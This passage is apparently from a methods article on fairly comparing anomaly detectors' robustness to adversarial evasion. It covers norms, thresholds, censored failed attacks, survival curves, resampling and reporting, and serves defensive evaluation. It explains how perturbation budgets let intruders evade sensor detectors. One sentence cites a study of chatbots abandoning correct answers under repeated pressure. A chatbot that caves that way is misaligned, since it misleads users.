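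*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) makes budgets comparable across Lp norms by scaling them in proportion to d^(1/p), where d is the number of features. For 100 features, an L∞ budget of 0.1 corresponds to an L2 budget of 1 and an L1 budget of 10. Dividing a perturbation's L2 size by √d gives the root-mean-square change per feature, which is easier to compare.

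This adjustment doesn't make detectors of different sizes equally hard to evade. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested classifiers on the same pictures at several resolutions and found that attacks needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel at higher resolutions. If this also holds for sensor data, a detector with a longer window may really be more fragile, and the evaluator should report that.

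The norm can also decide which detector wins. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert give a formula for classifiers that add up weighted features in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). For a detector of this kind, it becomes

smallest evading perturbation in Lp = (score − threshold) / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and w is the list of weights. Let detector A read one sensor with a weight of 1, and detector B add up 100 sensors with a weight of 0.1 each. Both score the original sample 1 above the threshold.

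| Norm | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 10 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.1 |

B is ten times as robust as A in L1, equally robust in L2 and a tenth as robust in L∞. B is harder to evade for an intruder who controls only the sensor that A reads, because moving a single sensor has little effect on B's score, but easier for one who can shift every sensor slightly.

Risse and colleagues found a similar reversal between two trained image classifiers, one more robust at an L∞ budget of 2/255 and the other at an L2 budget of 0.1.

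They also suggest judging the size of a budget against the distance between samples of different classes. With all features scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest such L∞ distance was 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.26 for motion-sensor data and 0.07 for traffic signs. A budget of 0.1 is therefore modest for digits but enough to turn one traffic sign into another. For an anomaly detector, the evaluator can compute the distance from each harmful original to the nearest normal sample. A budget above that distance lets the attack turn the original into recorded normal behaviour. A smaller budget can still change what a sample represents. Tramèr and colleagues changed what people saw in many digits with a budget of 0.4, well below the 0.88 between classes.

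### The alarm threshold

As in the pressure example, lowering a detector's threshold makes it look harder to evade. To see how large the effect can be, suppose the scores of normal samples follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an attack scores 4, and a perturbation of size 1 can lower the score by 1.

| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Evasion distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.91 |
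| 1% | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.36 |

The same detector looks 2.6 times as robust at a false-alarm rate of 5% as it does at 0.1%.

Setting the same target false-alarm rate for every detector may not be enough, because normal behaviour changes. In one experiment, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* set thresholds for a 1% rate on earlier traffic. On later traffic, the rates were 1.6%, 1.4% and 1.6% for three detectors. These differences are small, but the evaluator should still check the rates on later data.

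Reporting the AUROC instead avoids choosing a threshold but can make a useless detector look good. Two detectors in the same study, trained only on normal traffic, had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, they caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks, before anyone tried to evade them. Most attacks scored higher than typical normal traffic, but not higher than the highest-scoring 1% of it.

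### Ten attacks on each of two detectors

An evaluator attacks the same ten samples on detectors A and B, with a perturbation budget of 6. The attack evades A on eight samples, with perturbations of size 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and evades B on three, with sizes 1, 2 and 3. The successful perturbations have a mean size of 4 for A and 2 for B, so an average that leaves out failed attacks makes A look twice as robust, even though B resisted seven of the ten attacks and A resisted two.

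For each failure, the evaluator knows only that the attack found no adversarial example up to size 6. Recording the failure as "more than 6" keeps it in the comparison. With ten values in order, the median is midway between the fifth and the sixth. For A these are 4 and 5, so the median is 4.5. For B both are "more than 6", so the median is also "more than 6".

The whole curve gives more detail:

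| Largest perturbation allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples A still detects | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Samples B still detects | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Detector B is far better against an attacker who can use the whole budget, but slightly worse against one limited to a size of 2. With only ten samples, this small difference could easily be due to chance.

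Image researchers have used this kind of median for years. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) sets the perturbation size to infinity for failed attacks and to 0 for samples the model already misclassifies, so the median is the size at which accuracy falls to 50%. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a competition between attacks and defences, gave failed attacks a large fixed value instead.

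A mean is much more sensitive than a median to the value used for failures. Recording failures as 6 gives means of 4.4 for A and 4.8 for B, while recording them as 12 gives 5.6 and 9.0. The means computed with 6 are at least a defensible summary, because they equal the area under each detector's curve up to the budget, but 12 is an arbitrary choice.

When more than half of the attacks fail, the evaluator can report a lower percentile. For B, the third-smallest of the ten values is 3, the same as for A.

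### Failed attacks as censored data

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that these patients survived at least until the end, and they call such observations right-censored. Leaving these patients out would make a good treatment look bad, because only the patients who died would count. Survival analysis methods use both the observed deaths and the right-censored observations.

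Some robustness researchers already use survival analysis, though they measure time instead of perturbation size. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied how many rounds of pressure it took to make a chatbot abandon a correct answer. They treated conversations with no failure in eight rounds as censored, so they could analyse whether a model fails separately from when it fails. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, modelled how long image classifiers withstand evasion attacks. Deeper networks lasted slightly longer, but mainly because they take longer to compute each answer. Measuring perturbation size avoids this effect.

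If every attack searches up to the same budget, the survival curve is simply the share of samples still detected at each size, as in the table above. The special methods become useful when some searches stop early, for example because they run out of time. Then

share still detected after size s = product of (1 − h(u)) over all sizes u up to s

where h(u) is the number of samples evaded at size u, divided by the number that the attack has not yet evaded and is still searching. Consider five samples. The attack evades one at size 2 and another at size 4, runs out of time on a third after searching up to size 3, and fails on the other two up to size 6. At size 2, h is 1/5. At size 4, only three samples remain in the search, so h is 1/3. The estimated share still detected at size 6 is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. Dropping the unfinished search would give 50%, and counting it as a failed attack would give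 60%.

This estimate assumes that unfinished searches are as hard to complete as the rest, which is doubtful if difficult samples are the ones that time out. When only a few searches are unfinished, it is safer to report the range of possible results. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* does this for its exact solver, which sometimes reached its time limit. At the largest budget, the random forest's guaranteed detection rate was between 98.8% and 99.3%, depending on how the undecided cases would have turned out.

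The comparison with medicine is also limited because an attack can miss perturbations that evade the detector, whereas a patient who is alive after five years has certainly survived five years. A sample that resisted an attack up to size 6 may still have an evading perturbation of size 2. The curve therefore describes the detector under one particular attack.

### A procedure for comparing detectors

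The steps below are in the order in which the evaluator needs them.

1. Choose the same original samples for every detector, and the same unit for counting them. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compares detectors that read single moments with one that reads windows of 30 moments, and labels a window anomalous if any moment in it is under attack. If a window starts at every moment, an attack lasting ten moments appears in 39 windows, so missing it once counts as 39 misses for one detector and 10 for another. Counting whole attacks avoids this. The detectors also need the same labels, because small differences in how researchers define the true class can lead to contradictory conclusions, as Yao and colleagues found.

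2. Set each detector's threshold for the same false-alarm rate on the same unaltered normal data, then measure the rate again on later data. A threshold that maximises the F1 score, a common choice, can leave detectors with very different false-alarm rates.

3. Record which samples each detector already misses. Compare attack success rates only on samples that all the detectors catch, and report the detection rate under attack for the full set. Otherwise a poor detector can look robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the same kind of attack succeeded on about 37% of the samples that an autoencoder caught and 81% of those that a convolutional network caught, but the autoencoder had caught only 4.6% to begin with. Counting missed samples as perturbations of size 0 also mixes two things. If B in the ten-attack example had missed another five samples before the attack,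 its median would fall from more than 6 to 3.

4. Measure every perturbation with one norm on one scale, and give the attacker control of the same physical quantities for every detector. If one detector uses a longer window or extra features, the evaluator should alter the underlying readings and let each detector compute its own inputs.

5. Fix the validity rules and the harm check before running any attack. Otherwise it's tempting to keep the check that favours the new detector. Even a reasonable change can alter the order. When *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* began recalculating features that depend on each other, such as bytes per second, the convolutional network's worst detection rate rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, while a transformer's fell from 94.6% to 93.2%. The two networks changed places, although the differences are small enough to be chance.

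6. Tune the attack to each detector. Equal treatment means equal effort, such as the same number of queries and restarts, and not identical settings. Khan and Krawczyk cut their defended detector's AUROC by another nine points when they adapted the attack to the defence. A comparison that used the adapted attack on only one detector would penalise the detector that received the better test. AttackBench showed that even the choice of software library matters. Carlini and colleagues add that the attack has to stay within the stated limits on the attacker, because breaking them doesn't refute the defender's claim.

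7. Compare the detectors sample by sample, and calculate an interval for the difference. Some attacks are hard to hide from any detector, and pairing the results removes much of that variation.

### Intervals when windows overlap

Sensor data make the last step harder because neighbouring windows share readings. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured the effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When each window overlapped the next by 75%, there were nearly four times as many windows as with no overlap, but less than twice as much information. Intervals for the difference between two classifiers had to be 1.22 to 1.66 times as wide as those from the standard formula.

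In simulations at this overlap with two equally accurate classifiers, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% wrongly found a difference 16.9% of the time. Correcting for the dependence between neighbouring windows reduced this to 7.2%.

A common solution is the block bootstrap. The evaluator cuts the recording into blocks of consecutive windows, draws blocks at random with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) draws the same blocks for both methods, which preserves the pairing. It warns that the interval is too narrow if the dependence lasts longer than a block. Blocks may not fully solve the problem. On a short and strongly dependent series, *tsbootstrap* (2026) found that block intervals contained the true value about 70% of the time, compared with 27.8% for ordinary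 bootstrap intervals.

The unit to resample depends on the claim. If the evaluator wants to know which detector would do better against new attacks, each attack is one independent unit, however many windows it fills. Shi and colleagues simulated the equivalent case, where the claim is about people who weren't in the data. Treating windows as independent produced false differences 72.4% of the time, while using one average per person reduced the rate to 5.5%.

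Many industrial datasets therefore provide very little evidence for comparing detectors. The WADI water testbed, for instance, has only 15 attacks. If two detectors are equally good, there is still a 3.5% chance that one of them does better on 12 or more of those attacks, and a 12% chance that one does better on 11 or more. With five attacks, there is a 6% chance that one does better on all five.

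Training the same detectors several times doesn't increase the number of independent detectors in a comparison. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* trained four models five times each and tested whether the more robust ones also caught more unfamiliar attacks. Treating the 20 results as independent gave a p-value below 0.001, but a test on the four models' averages gave 0.21.

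### When a single score is defensible

A single score works well when the operator has settled everything it depends on. If a water utility knows which valves an intruder can reach, how many false alarms its staff can handle and what counts as harm, the detection rate under attack in those conditions is probably the right basis for a decision. One score is also reasonable for tracking updates of the same detector, provided the test stays the same and the evaluator occasionally checks that the attack still suits the detector. If one detector's curve lies above the other's at every attack budget, any sensible summary will give the same ranking.

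When the curves cross, a single score requires weights for the perturbation sizes. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* starts from a general formula that multiplies performance at each perturbation size by the probability of that size and adds the results. For the two detectors in the ten-attack example, suppose the largest perturbation attackers can manage is 1 for 60% of them, 2 for 30% and 6 for 10%. The expected detection rate is then 89% for A and 85% for B. If the shares are instead 40%, 30% and 30%, it is 73% for A and 81% for B. The score is only as reliable as the estimated shares, and most operators have little evidence for them.

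Averages over unrelated datasets are harder to defend, because a buyer such as a bank can't use them to decide which detector to buy. Röchner and colleagues ranked five detectors on a large collection of anomaly-detection datasets. A trivial method that only counts extreme values came second, ahead of two well-known neural methods, even though it can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points.

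Röchner and colleagues also discuss an argument that researchers should stick to a few standard measures, because a wider choice makes it easier to find one on which their own detector wins. They answer that the application should determine the measure and that researchers in each area should agree on it in advance. This seems right, and a single evaluator can do something similar by writing down the main measure before running the attack.

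A robustness score also can't replace a test on unfamiliar attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the random forest and XGBoost were so hard to evade, but on average they caught only 76.2% and 40.2%, respectively, of a type of attack left out of training. The averages hide large differences between training runs. The transformer caught 88.2% of an unfamiliar botnet's traffic in one run and none in the other four, so it makes sense to report each run separately.

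### A reporting table

The example column describes a hypothetical autoencoder that monitors a pumping station and makes one decision a minute. The attacker controls pumps and valves, and a simulator computes the resulting sensor readings.

| What to state | Why | What its absence hides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Defines the claim that others can test | An unrealistically weak attacker | Knows the whole detector; controls 12 settings but can't forge readings |
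| Original samples | Shows how much evidence there is | Thousands of windows from a handful of attacks | 600 five-minute windows, none overlapping, from 30 simulated attacks |
| False-alarm rate | A lower threshold is harder to evade | Robustness that comes from extra false alarms | Target 0.1%; measured 0.15% the following month, about two a day |
| Ordinary detection rate | Missed samples need no alteration | A poor detector that resists attacks on the few samples it catches | 480 of 600 (80%) |
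| Scale | Gives the perturbation a physical meaning | Whether 0.5 is a small or a large change | Standard deviations of normal data; 1 is 12 percentage points of valve opening |
| Norm, inputs and budget | The possible L2 size grows with the number of inputs | Unequal limits on the attacker | L∞ up to 0.5 on 60 inputs (12 settings at 5 time steps), so L2 up to 3.9 |
| Harm check | Decides which evading samples count | Neutralised samples among the successes | Simulated supply pressure below 2 bar for three minutes; chosen before the attack |
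| Attack and effort | A weak attack flatters the detector | A search that stopped too soon | Gradient attack and random search, 5 starts, 10,000 queries per sample; doubling the queries added no successes |
| Every outcome | Failures are evidence too | An average over the easiest samples | Of 480 attacked: 180 truly adversarial, 60 evaded only by becoming harmless, 240 still flagged |
| Rates with their totals | Papers divide by different totals | Samples the detector missed from the start | Attack success 180 of 480 (37.5%); detection under attack 300 of 600 (50%) |
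| Sizes, with failures above the budget | Shows how success depends on the budget | A detector that fails at tiny perturbations | A quarter of the 480 evade at 0.3 or less; median above 0.5 |
| Interval | 30 attacks are a small sample | Differences that could be chance | Attack success 27% to 48%, resampling whole attacks; treating windows as independent would give 33% to 42% |
| Training runs | Training involves chance | One lucky run | Attack success 34% to 41% over five runs |
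| Paired difference | Removes variation that both detectors share | Whether the new detector is really better | Detection under attack 9 points above the old detector's; interval 1 to 17 points |
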